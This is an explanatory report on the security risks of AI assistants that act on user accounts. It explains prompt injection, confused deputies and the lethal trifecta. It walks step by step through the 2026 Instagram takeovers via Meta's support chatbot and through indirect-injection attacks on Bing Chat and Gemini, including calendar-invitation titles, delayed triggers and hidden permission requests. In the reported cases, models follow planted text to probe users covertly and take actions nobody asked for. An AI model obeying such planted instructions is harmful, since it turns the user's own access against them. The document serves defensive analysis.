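# Security risks of AI assistants that can act on user accounts in large consumer online services

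## What an assistant with tools can do, and why that changes a platform's security

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues text one small piece (a "token") at a time. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it could do little besides answer questions. The large consumer services have since added tools, which are functions the model can trigger in the surrounding software, such as searching a mailbox, creating a calendar entry, sending a message or resetting a password. Many also offer connectors, which let the assistant access another service using a key the user has granted. Someone who connects Gmail to ChatGPT, or uses Gemini inside Google's apps, has an assistant that can read private messages and act on the account.

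Platforms have always had to keep strangers out of accounts. An assistant lets a stranger influence an account without getting into it, by writing something the assistant later reads. How this works depends on the software around the model, and one harmless request shows most of it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Find Anna's email and add the dinner to my calendar." The user has already connected a mailbox and a calendar by signing in to each and agreeing to a list of permissions. Each service then issued an access token (a secret string, unrelated to the tokens of text above) that the assistant's software presents whenever it makes a call on the user's behalf. The steps below follow the loop in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models. Other companies' assistants work in much the same way.

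1. The software assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will process at once. It contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the conversation so far and the user's sentence.
2. The model produces a structured request: the name of the mail-search tool, with "Anna" and "dinner" as its arguments. Nothing has touched the mailbox yet. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."
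3. Ordinary code takes the request, attaches the user's access token and calls the mail service. The service checks the token and returns the matching message.
4. The software adds the text of Anna's message to the context and sends everything back to the model.
5. The context now includes a day, a time and a restaurant, and the model produces a second request, this time for the tool that creates calendar entries. The software may ask the user to approve it before running it.
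6. The calendar service's confirmation goes back into the context, and the model writes a short reply to the user. Since the reply contains no further tool request, the loop ends.

The security problem arises at step 4, because Anna wrote part of the text the model uses to produce its next action. This is unavoidable, since the user never typed the date and the assistant needs the email's content to do the job. But anyone who has the address can send mail to the mailbox, and a search for "Anna" can return a message from a stranger who chose that display name. The examples in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* show that its interface puts the tool's result inside a message with the role "user", the same role used for the words the person typed. A label marks the block as a tool result, but how much that label affects the model's output depends on training.

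### What the permission checks can and cannot catch

Authentication establishes who someone is, usually with a password or a code, while authorisation determines what that person, or a program acting for them, may do. The user in the example went through authentication when signing in to the mail service. From then on, the service makes an authorisation check on every call to determine whether the token permits that action on that account.

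What an assistant can do in an account depends on its token's scopes. A scope defines what an app may do in a Google account, and Google has separate scopes for reading mail and for sending it. Scopes are a firm limit because ordinary code enforces them outside the model, so no wording in an email can change them. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT can reach only what the connected Google account can already see, and actions fail if a workplace administrator has not approved the scopes they need.

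When a call falls within the granted scopes, the check has little information for judging whether the user wanted it. Suppose Anna's message had led the model to request that last month's bank statements be sent to an outside address. The token is genuine, the user did grant permission to send, and the mail service receives a valid call with no record of who prompted it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies a general mismatch between agents and OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most such tokens. According to the paper, the standard's designers assumed applications with predictable behaviour and a single authenticated party. An assistant fits that assumption badly because its next call can depend on the last email in its context.

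Users can also make an assistant ask for approval before it acts. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions", the last only for eligible apps or accounts. These settings control when ChatGPT asks before using its access, but the access itself stays the same until the user disconnects the app. Even under "Always ask", ChatGPT still has all the access the token grants, and the user has to spot the one wrong request among many routine ones.

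It would be much simpler if the model could reliably tell Anna's words from the user's. Telephone companies once faced a similar problem. Older switches took control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch worked as a command. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the weakness lasted until AT&T redesigned the switch to carry commands on a separate channel, which became the standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and a poorly written program passes it on as part of its own query. Programmers can fix this completely with parameterised queries, which send the user's entry in a form the database engine can never run as a command.

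Nobody has found a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database engine is designed to treat instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, and both help. But David C objects that these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, so it is quite possible that no one will ever fully remove the weakness.

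That argument is about guarantees and does not imply that attacks usually work. In July 2026 an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running in a mode that screens actions automatically. None succeeded. The software developer Simon Willison, who discusses the test in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, wanted more independent confirmation and said that an attack through a malicious software package might still get past the screening. A well-defended assistant may resist every attack in a test set even if its developers cannot prove that it will resist the next one.

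### Prompt injection, confused deputies and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the user or operator. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the assistant. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in something the assistant will read while serving an innocent user, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. A recruiter's software then passes the CV to a model for scoring.

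Definitions of prompt injection vary. Willison, who coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, uses it only for cases where trusted and untrusted text mix. He uses "jailbreaking" for a user who talks a model into saying something embarrassing. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss the issue as a public-relations problem. The Frontier Model Forum counts both the direct and indirect forms as prompt injection. For an assistant that reads a user's mail, the indirect form is the main worry, because the victim does nothing wrong and may notice nothing unusual. The direct form matters more when the assistant can act on accounts that do not belong to the person typing.

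An assistant steered by a stranger's text becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The stranger can then act through the assistant on a mailbox they could not open themselves. In conventional software, programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

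Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward, which together let an attacker steal data. A single mail connector can supply all three. The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack in which an unknown sender emails the user hidden instructions for the assistant to collect sensitive messages and forward them. The inbox is the private data, the stranger's email is the untrusted content, and the ability to send mail is the outward channel. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The Forum suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the assistant's access to the inbox, or limiting outgoing mail to approved recipients, but concedes that each makes the assistant less useful.

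By June 2025 Willison had collected examples from ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Microsoft Copilot and about a dozen other products, the earliest from April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, and other kinds of damage require fewer conditions. A planted instruction that causes an assistant to delete files does harm without any data leaving the account. Similarly, an attacker who gets an assistant to change an account's contact address to one the attacker controls may be able to take over the account without first extracting any messages.

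### How each connector adds to the attack surface

An attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put something into a system or get something out. In a conventional service, the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks at each point. The mail program has to display hostile mail safely and the calendar has to handle hostile invitations, but a malicious invitation seldom gives anyone control of outgoing mail. An assistant brings text from every source into one context and produces every action from that context. In principle, any source can then lead to any action, so the number of possible attack paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of actions.

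An assistant might read six kinds of material that outsiders can write: incoming mail, calendar invitations, shared documents, direct messages, web pages and public comments. If it can also perform five actions (send mail, create an event, share a file, make a purchase and change a setting), there are 6 × 5 = 30 paths from a source to an action. If the user then connects a team chat service in which the assistant can both read and post, that adds one source and one action, raising the number of paths to 7 × 6 = 42.

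The chat connector adds twelve paths from a source to an action. Five run from chat messages to the existing actions, six run from the existing sources to a chat post, and one runs from a chat message to a chat post. In general, an assistant with *m* sources and *n* actions gains *m* + *n* + 1 paths from a connector that adds one of each, so each such connector adds more paths than the one before. Here, a read-only connector would have added five paths, and a post-only connector six.

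Many of the paths in these counts are harmless or already blocked. For example, an invitation that results in an event is the feature working as intended. The counts also leave out attacks that chain actions together. If an attack can use two actions in a row, the 30 paths become 6 × 5 × 5 = 150, and the 42 become 7 × 6 × 6 = 252. These sequences matter because authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none is harmful alone, as Kexin Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu adds that an assistant with memory can store planted text in one session and act on it weeks later in an unrelated one, which a single-session test would miss.

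The practical difficulty for a platform's security team is how work is divided. Eleven of the twelve new paths connect the chat service to something that already existed, so a review of the chat connector alone covers only the twelfth. Often no team reviews the combination. Willison makes this complaint about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, which encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers.

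### What companies had deployed by late 2026

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, and the research firm Sacra reports that an OpenAI product lead put the number at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026. Its connected apps include Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. Since 28 August, subscribers on several paid plans have been able to connect more than one Google account and search them in the same conversation. Some plugins let adults in the US trade assets from within ChatGPT, but the user must confirm each trade separately through a step the financial provider controls. Eligible users can also create tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so the sender of the email decides when the assistant runs, possibly while the user is asleep. The task pauses if an action needs approval, and the user can restrict it to certain senders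 or subjects.

Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Alphabet figures reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Users can tell Gemini by voice to search, archive and delete Gmail messages, a feature introduced in Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*. Google also offers background tasks that draft and send email on a schedule or when a condition is met. In May, the company announced Gemini Spark, an assistant that can manage mail and make purchases, and promised that it would not spend money or send email automatically (Brown, 2026, *Gemini Spark is a 'proactive' AI agent to manage your Gmail*). Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes a plan for Gemini to carry out tasks across several apps on phones, starting in summer 2026 with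 the latest Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel models.

The ChatGPT and Gemini totals count everyone who uses the product. Fewer people must have connected a mailbox or allowed an assistant to send mail, but even one user in a hundred would be at least ten million people for each product.

Microsoft and Anthropic sell similar assistants under the name Cowork. In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's inbox without asking for approval. Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January, first to its highest-paying subscribers and within days to those on the $20 plan.

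Meta came later to personal assistants, launching Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud for each user. Meta says it can send email, book travel, fill out forms in a browser and pay for things, and that it checks with the user before it sends or buys. Users choose whether it can only read their email or also send it. Muse is available in the US, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta executives told Axios that too many approval requests can lead people to approve them by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them.

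All of these assistants act with the authority of a user who has signed in and granted access. Meta's other product, its support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, is also offered to people who cannot log in, in selected cases in the US and Canada. These people have no session or token for the assistant to use, so it has to act with the platform's own authority while it is still unclear who is asking. It can reset passwords and change privacy and profile settings (Meta, 2026), as well as two-factor authentication and contact information (Meta, *Customer support*). Meta previewed the assistant in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) and began the wide rollout on 19 March 2026. By June, hackers were saying that they had used it to take over prominent Instagram accounts, according to a press report collected by BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies'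 human-rights records.

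## When the assistant holds the platform's own authority: the Instagram account takeovers of 2026

Account recovery lets people back into an account when they cannot log in. They may have forgotten the password or lost access to the email address they signed up with, so the platform has to accept weaker evidence of identity than it would at login. A thief who lacks the password can claim to be an owner who forgot it.

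This makes account recovery an attractive target even when the login page is secure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026, Instagram fixed a bug that had let an outsider trigger large numbers of password-reset emails. Instagram said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, and an outsider can do little with a reset email they cannot read. A few months later, attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to send the reset messages to them, and it did.

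### How the takeovers worked

Attackers shared videos of the method on Telegram and X. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) and *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) report much the same steps.

1. The attacker picked an account and found out roughly where its owner lived. Lists of account owners' home cities circulate online, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).
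2. The attacker connected through a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and chose a location near the owner's.
3. The attacker started an ordinary password reset and opened a chat with the support assistant.
4. In the chat, the attacker gave the victim's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
5. A one-time code arrived at the new address. The attacker typed it into the chat, which then displayed a button for resetting the password.
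6. The attacker set a new password and took over the account.

The VPN mattered because Meta uses location to help judge whether a request comes from the account's owner. In December 2025, Meta said its recovery systems were better than ever at recognising a person's usual device and familiar locations. Its March announcement described an AI system preventing a takeover after it detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each of these could have looked harmless to a human reviewer. An attacker who uses a VPN to appear to be in the owner's home city avoids the first of these warning signs.

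The one-time code proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address the attacker had supplied a minute earlier. Access to that address would have been evidence of owning the account only if the address had already belonged to the account.

Sources describe the message differently. The videos show a code, while Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, mentions a password-reset link. Both may be right, since The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes an eight-digit code followed by a link.

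Meta added an optional selfie video to its recovery methods in 2025. Malwarebytes and The Decoder report that some attackers faced a further identity check and passed it with fake video generated from the victim's public Instagram photos. The Decoder attributes this claim to a security blog called The CyberSec Guru. The claim is less certain than the rest because Meta does not mention it in its letter.

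### When it happened

The sources disagree on when the takeovers began and ended. The main dates are as follows:

- 19 March 2026: Meta begins the wide rollout of the support assistant. For logged-in users, actions such as password resets work only on Facebook at first, according to Meta, but the help for people who cannot log in already covers some Instagram cases.
- Late March: The method first comes up in Telegram channels, according to The CyberSec Guru, as cited by The Decoder.
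- 17 April: The breach begins, according to Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).
- 31 May: Instructions spread across several Telegram channels. Meta discovers the flaw and disables the tool the same day.
- 1 June: The story is now widely known through 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* and other reports. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, announces that the company has resolved the issue.
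- 2 June: More users report losing their accounts.
- 5 June: Meta writes to Nebraska's attorney general, and its filing in Maine becomes public the same day.

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing 404 Media, also dates the Telegram discussion to March. This is compatible with the April start date, since people may have discussed the weakness for some weeks before anyone used it, or Meta's records may not identify the earliest cases. If Meta's dates are correct, attackers had 44 days before the company noticed.

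The Decoder dates the fix to the evening of Friday 29 May, two days earlier than Meta does. Meta's letter is the better evidence because it is a formal statement to a state official from the company that had the logs.

Claims that the attack still worked after the fix are harder to judge. On 2 June, members of the same Telegram channels said it still worked, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported claims by others that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still reach the software behind it. Meta wrote that on 31 May it had removed the vulnerable code from its live service and cancelled every outstanding reset link.

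Some of the later reports may have come from the clean-up. Stone had warned that people might receive password-reset notifications or face security questions at login, which a worried user would mistake for a new attack. Victims may also have found out late about earlier thefts. Members of the Telegram channels were advertising stolen usernames and had a reason to claim they could still get more. None of this rules out a second flaw, and The CyberSec Guru described another method, through Facebook's recovery process, that it said Meta had not yet fixed.

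### How many accounts, and what the attackers gained

Meta reported in its Maine filing that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in that state. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) gives the figure as "at least 20,225". But Meta's letter to Nebraska describes its count of 37 people in that state as an upper bound. That count covers users whose password someone reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had "likely" entered. It may include owners who used the tool legitimately. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is a maximum for this group. The count excludes anyone whose password the attackers reset but whose account had two-factor authentication.

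The Maine form does not state whether the total is for the US or the world, but the state counts suggest it is worldwide. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million people and 67 affected users. The same rate across the US would give about 6,700 affected users, fewer than the total. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and sought-after usernames may be more common in other states.

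An attacker who got into an account could read the owner's direct messages, email address, phone number, date of birth, posts and activity history. Meta's letter also lists "connected accounts and linked services", so the damage could extend beyond Instagram. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at.

The best-known accounts affected were the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and that of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages on both. Malwarebytes also lists the cosmetics retailer Sephora as a victim. According to The Next Web, Meta confirmed that the Obama White House account had been hacked but disputed that the attackers had used this method.

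Many attackers wanted the username itself. Instagram's early users registered short names and common words, and collectors pay for these on an underground market. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers behind one video said they had taken names with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars. The Decoder relays an estimate of over $1 million for two names. Neither outlet documents a sale at such prices, but even a few thousand dollars is a good return on one chat with the assistant. Earlier thieves had to trick the owner into giving up a password, break into the owner's email, or bribe someone at a phone company to redirect the owner's number.

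### Whether two-factor authentication held

Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password at login, usually a code from the owner's phone. The Decoder reported that the attack bypassed it entirely. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed against any account that had it, even in its weakest form, a code sent by text message.

Distinguishing between resetting a password and logging in resolves most of the conflict. Attackers could request a reset on a protected account and perhaps change its password, but they still lacked the code from the owner's phone needed to log in. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to make this distinction. Meta likewise said in its letter that whoever reset the password could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

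There is one contrary report, from Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta. She said that someone had taken over a secondary account of hers with a four-letter username even though it had two-factor authentication. According to Android Authority, this happened after Meta's announced fix, so the attacker may have used another method. Meta's count includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether the attack also worked on accounts that had it. But the attackers, who had every reason to boast, and Meta both say that two-factor authentication stopped this attack, so it very probably did in nearly all cases.

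Two-factor authentication protected accounts only if the recovery process left it in place. A platform that lets its assistant remove it for people who have lost their phones needs a check at least as strong as the second factor itself. Otherwise an attacker can ask the assistant to turn off two-factor authentication and then reset the password.

### A missing check or a bad design

Meta blamed an ordinary programming error. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," the company wrote, but "a bug in a separate code path" meant that the system did not compare the email address the requester supplied with the one on the account, so it sent the link to unfamiliar addresses it should have rejected. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the same explanation from the letter to Maine. If this is right, a plain web form connected to the same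 code would have had the same flaw, and a tester could have found it by entering an address not registered to the account.

Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. Willison (2026) was astonished that Meta's bot could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process", and advised companies not to build support bots that allow an account takeover in one step. Schneier argued that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class, because "LLM chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this application."

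Meta is probably right about the immediate cause. The videos fit either diagnosis, because they show an address being entered and a code being returned, but not which component failed to check the address. Meta has an obvious interest in describing a narrow bug rather than a flawed product, but misleading a state attorney general would be risky. The repair Meta promised before any relaunch, a check of the supplied address against existing account information, is also the one its diagnosis calls for.

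If so, the case is weaker evidence for Schneier's view than it first appears, because a more trustworthy model would not have helped if it was never meant to make the comparison. Willison's objection still holds, though. With the tool working as intended, one missing comparison was enough to give a stranger any account that lacked two-factor authentication. A more cautious design would have required a second check, such as confirmation from the original email address or from a device the owner had already verified. The CyberSec Guru proposed both kinds of confirmation.

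### Why it hardly counts as prompt injection

The Decoder called the attack "a prompt injection with particularly expensive consequences", arguing that a language model cannot reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Willison uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text, and wrote that this one hardly qualified. The attacker typed directly to a support tool and made the kind of request it was meant to handle.

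Even the broader definition of prompt injection, which includes direct injection, fits poorly, because it requires the model to follow the attacker instead of the operator. Meta wanted the assistant to help people who said they were locked out, and by Meta's account it did. The label would fit if Meta had told the model to verify ownership and attackers had got it to skip that check, but the published videos and Meta's letter give no sign of that. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures that lists the case among 1,901 AI incidents, also describes hackers "tricking" the chatbot, although the trick was little more than a false claim to own the account.

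The label matters because it affects which remedy a company chooses. A company that thinks it has a prompt-injection problem may install a filter for suspicious messages. But an owner who has lost access to an old mailbox would type almost the same words as these attackers did, so a filter strict enough to stop the attackers would also block the owners the tool is meant to help.

"Confused deputy" is a better description, and both Malwarebytes and The Decoder use it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, formally defines the problem in terms of a user *U*, a deputy *D*, and a privilege (*o*, *r*), which is a right *r* over an object *o*. A confused deputy exists when *U* lacks the privilege, *D* has it, and *D* exercises it because of a request from *U*. On Instagram, *U* was the attacker, *D* was Meta's recovery system, *o* was the victim's account,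 and *r* was the right to reset its password.

The paper's classic example involves no AI. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the billing file in that directory as the destination. The compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change. In both cases the requester supplied one detail, a filename or an email address, and the software used its own authority to act on it.

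During account recovery, a locked-out owner, like an attacker, has no working access to the account. If a privilege means what the system currently lets someone do, then restoring the owner's access also meets all four conditions. Recovery software is meant to use the platform's authority for people who cannot use their own, so its security depends on how it tells owners from strangers.

### Where the check belongs

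The pseudocode below compares two ways of making that decision. It is an illustration and not Meta's code.

```
# Version A: the conversation decides

instructions to the model:
    "Make sure the user owns the account,
     then call send_reset_link."

function send_reset_link(account, email):
    send new_link(account) to email

# Version B: the recovery function decides

function send_reset_link(account, email):
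    known = emails confirmed on account
            before this request began
    if email is not in known:
        refuse
    else:
        send new_link(account) to email
```

In version A, the only barrier is an instruction in the model's context. The model may follow it almost every time, but an attacker can reword the request and try again in a new chat. In version B, even if an attacker completely misleads the model, the link can only go to an address the owner confirmed earlier.

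The function must compare the address with those on file "before this request began" because the attackers started by asking the assistant to add a new address. If the function used the addresses on file at the moment of the check, an attacker could get the new address added and then pass. The tool that adds addresses therefore needs its own check. A stricter variant of version B would remove the email argument, so the model could not choose where the link is sent.

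Meta's explanation suggests a third situation, in which the company intended to have the check but one route into the recovery system skipped it. A large service may offer recovery through a website, an app and a support chat. If each does its own checking, the company could omit a check whenever it adds another route. Putting the check inside the function they all share would protect every route, including any added later. In its letter, Meta promises to fix the check "in the Instagram recovery entry point" and to review similar processes on its other platforms. That promise doesn't make clear whether Meta will move the check into a shared function.

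Checking which program called the function is also not enough, because a request from Meta's own support tool would look genuine no matter who was typing in the chat. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in a chain of assistants handling invoices, where the last service accepts a valid credential and makes the payment.

Version B turns away owners who have lost access to every address on file. They need another, slower route, such as an identity check with a waiting period. There was strong pressure to avoid such delays. The CyberSec Guru, quoted by Krebs on Security, says that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta had reported that its relative success rate in recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the US and Canada during 2025. That figure covers only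 owners who get back in, so a company also has to measure how many strangers get in to know whether it has made recovery too easy.

### What changes when software replaces support staff

Human agents can also fail to verify a requester's identity, although The Next Web asserts that one would have done so in this case. In April 2025, attackers linked to the Scattered Spider group got into the British retailer Marks & Spencer by impersonating an employee and persuading its IT help desk, through a contractor, to reset that person's credentials. The company suspended online clothing and home orders for 46 days and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same group had used the technique on two casino operators in 2023.

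The remedies that *Data Governance* recommends for help desks would also suit an assistant. Verification should not depend on facts an attacker can look up, which would rule out the owner's home city. The help desk's authority should also be separate from the authority to grant access. On Instagram, the assistant could then open a recovery request, but another system would decide whether to grant it.

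Automation makes each attempt much faster. Meta advertised replies in under five seconds at any hour, and an attacker could finish a takeover within minutes. Recovering an account took longer. Victims told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human, and The CyberSec Guru estimated that Meta's manual review took days, by which time the thief could have sold the username.

The Instagram attack was also easier to repeat at scale. The Marks & Spencer attackers had to convince a person that they were a particular employee, and doing so got them into one company. On Instagram, anyone who had seen the video could use the method on account after account. Meta's total averages up to about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days, though the pace probably rose sharply at the end as the instructions spread. Human support staff can handle only so many calls, and a sudden run of similar requests might make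 one of them suspicious. Software has no such limits unless its developers add them, for example by capping recoveries or alerting staff when many accounts get new addresses at once.

Human agents are also inconsistent, which gives some protection. A caller who deceives one may fail with the next, and an agent who becomes suspicious can warn colleagues. When software lacks a check, the same gap is open to everyone until somebody repairs it. But a single repair then closes it for everyone. Meta could disable one tool and cancel all its outstanding reset links in a day, whereas a company whose staff have been handing out passwords has to retrain them all.

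## How a stranger's text becomes an instruction to the assistant

The people who took over Instagram accounts had to open a chat with Meta's assistant and ask for what they wanted. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead leaves text for an assistant to read while it helps someone else.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept in February 2023. Earlier work had assumed that whoever attacked a language model was also the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues argued that once a model fetches outside text, processing that text is much like running a program written by a stranger. Against an assistant with tools, an attack goes as follows:

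1. The attacker writes instructions into something the assistant is likely to read, such as an email or a web page.
2. The user asks for something innocent, such as a summary of today's mail.
3. The software fetches the attacker's text along with everything else and adds it to the context.
4. The model treats part of that text as a command and produces a tool request the user never wanted.
5. Ordinary code runs the tool with the user's access token.

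The attacker performs only the first step. The rest is the same loop that put Anna's dinner in the calendar.

Greshake and colleagues tested this attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on a mock assistant they built with simulated mail, an address book and a memory. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in the user's browser, so they hid instructions in a part of the page that visitors don't see. In one session, the hidden text told the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't tell it what to say. When a tester asked about tomorrow's weather, Bing Chat answered, then asked about the tester's plans and work. After the tester said "journalist", it asked whether they wrote under their real name.

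Bing Chat's filters ended a session when a user typed certain hostile prompts, but they did not cover web pages, so the same kind of text worked when the model read it there. In a mock assistant, a planted email caused the model to forward the email's own instructions to people in the user's address book.

The study gave individual examples of these attacks and did not measure how often they worked. The researchers also had no access to the assistants that could then act on real accounts. Two years later, a different group attacked an assistant of this kind that was available to hundreds of millions of people.

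### Calendar invitations and Gemini

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini, on the web and on phones, and on the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. Most of the attacks began with a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions. Invitations suit attackers because the sender chooses the title and, under some settings, Google Calendar adds the event before the recipient responds. The attacker needs only the victim's email address.

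The victim then asks Gemini what is on their calendar this week. Gemini has a central model that plans the work and calls specialised components for the calendar, mail, home devices and phone functions. As a partial defence, Google prevents these components from starting one another and keeps each one's context private. But the calendar component has to return its results to the central model, and those results include the title the attacker wrote.

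The planted text contained an instruction for the central model to act only after the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you. This delay got around Google's restrictions on chaining one component to another. The user had only checked a calendar and replied politely before the window opened.

The researchers got the assistants to read abuse aloud, recommend an investment, delete an event, turn on a boiler and open internet-connected windows. On Android, Gemini could also launch other apps, which let the researchers estimate a phone's location from its internet address, start a download, and put the user on a Zoom call with the camera running. They could also send meeting titles and an email's subject line to a server they controlled. They ran all the tests on their own accounts.

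The paper counts 14 scenarios, but it presents two of them (phishing and a self-spreading email) as extensions of other demonstrations and relies on earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger for a third (false information through stored memory). It rates the risk of each scenario with and without the defences it proposes.

| Scenario | Initial risk | With proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
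| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, self-spreading email | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| False information through memory | Low | Very low |

Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. A typical invitation attack scores (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4.

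None of the six scores measures how often Gemini follows the planted text or how many people would want to try the attack. "Very likely" here means easy to attempt. The paper reports that 73% of the threats are high risk or worse, but its list shows 10 of 14, or 71%.

The lower ratings are also estimates. Nassi and colleagues judged that beating their proposed defences would take considerable AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of work. These requirements lower the likelihood score to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely".

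Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025. By late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions, and it had rerun the researchers' attacks with many variations. In its statement, Google thanked the researchers but called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on the live product.

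### Messages that arrive as phone notifications

Less than two months after Google introduced its defences, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported a way past them. On 17 August 2025, it told Google that it could again open windows and start Zoom calls through Gemini. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes trial and error, and does not mention the computing cluster or inside knowledge that the earlier estimate had assumed. This is a reason to distrust predictions of how hard a defence will be to beat, though it does not directly refute the estimate, because Google's defences were not identical to the set the estimate covered.

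Phone notifications gave attackers a new way to get instructions to the assistant. Gemini on Android can read notifications aloud, so a message sent through WhatsApp, SMS, Slack, Signal, Instagram or Messenger could put instructions into its context. People are most likely to use this feature when they can't look at the screen, for example while driving.

The planted text could also cause harm without Gemini using a tool, by making it announce a message that one of the user's real contacts had never sent. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because the model could take one from the other notifications. A user who would ignore a text from an unknown number might well act on what sounds like a request from their manager.

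To trigger tools, SafeBreach had to get past a new check, because the old method of waiting for a polite reply now failed every time. As far as the researchers could tell from outside, Google's software compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output to see whether a bare "yes" made sense as permission. They found ways to make that output include both a harmless question and a request for permission that the user would not notice. When the user said yes to the question, the software counted it as consent to the hidden request.

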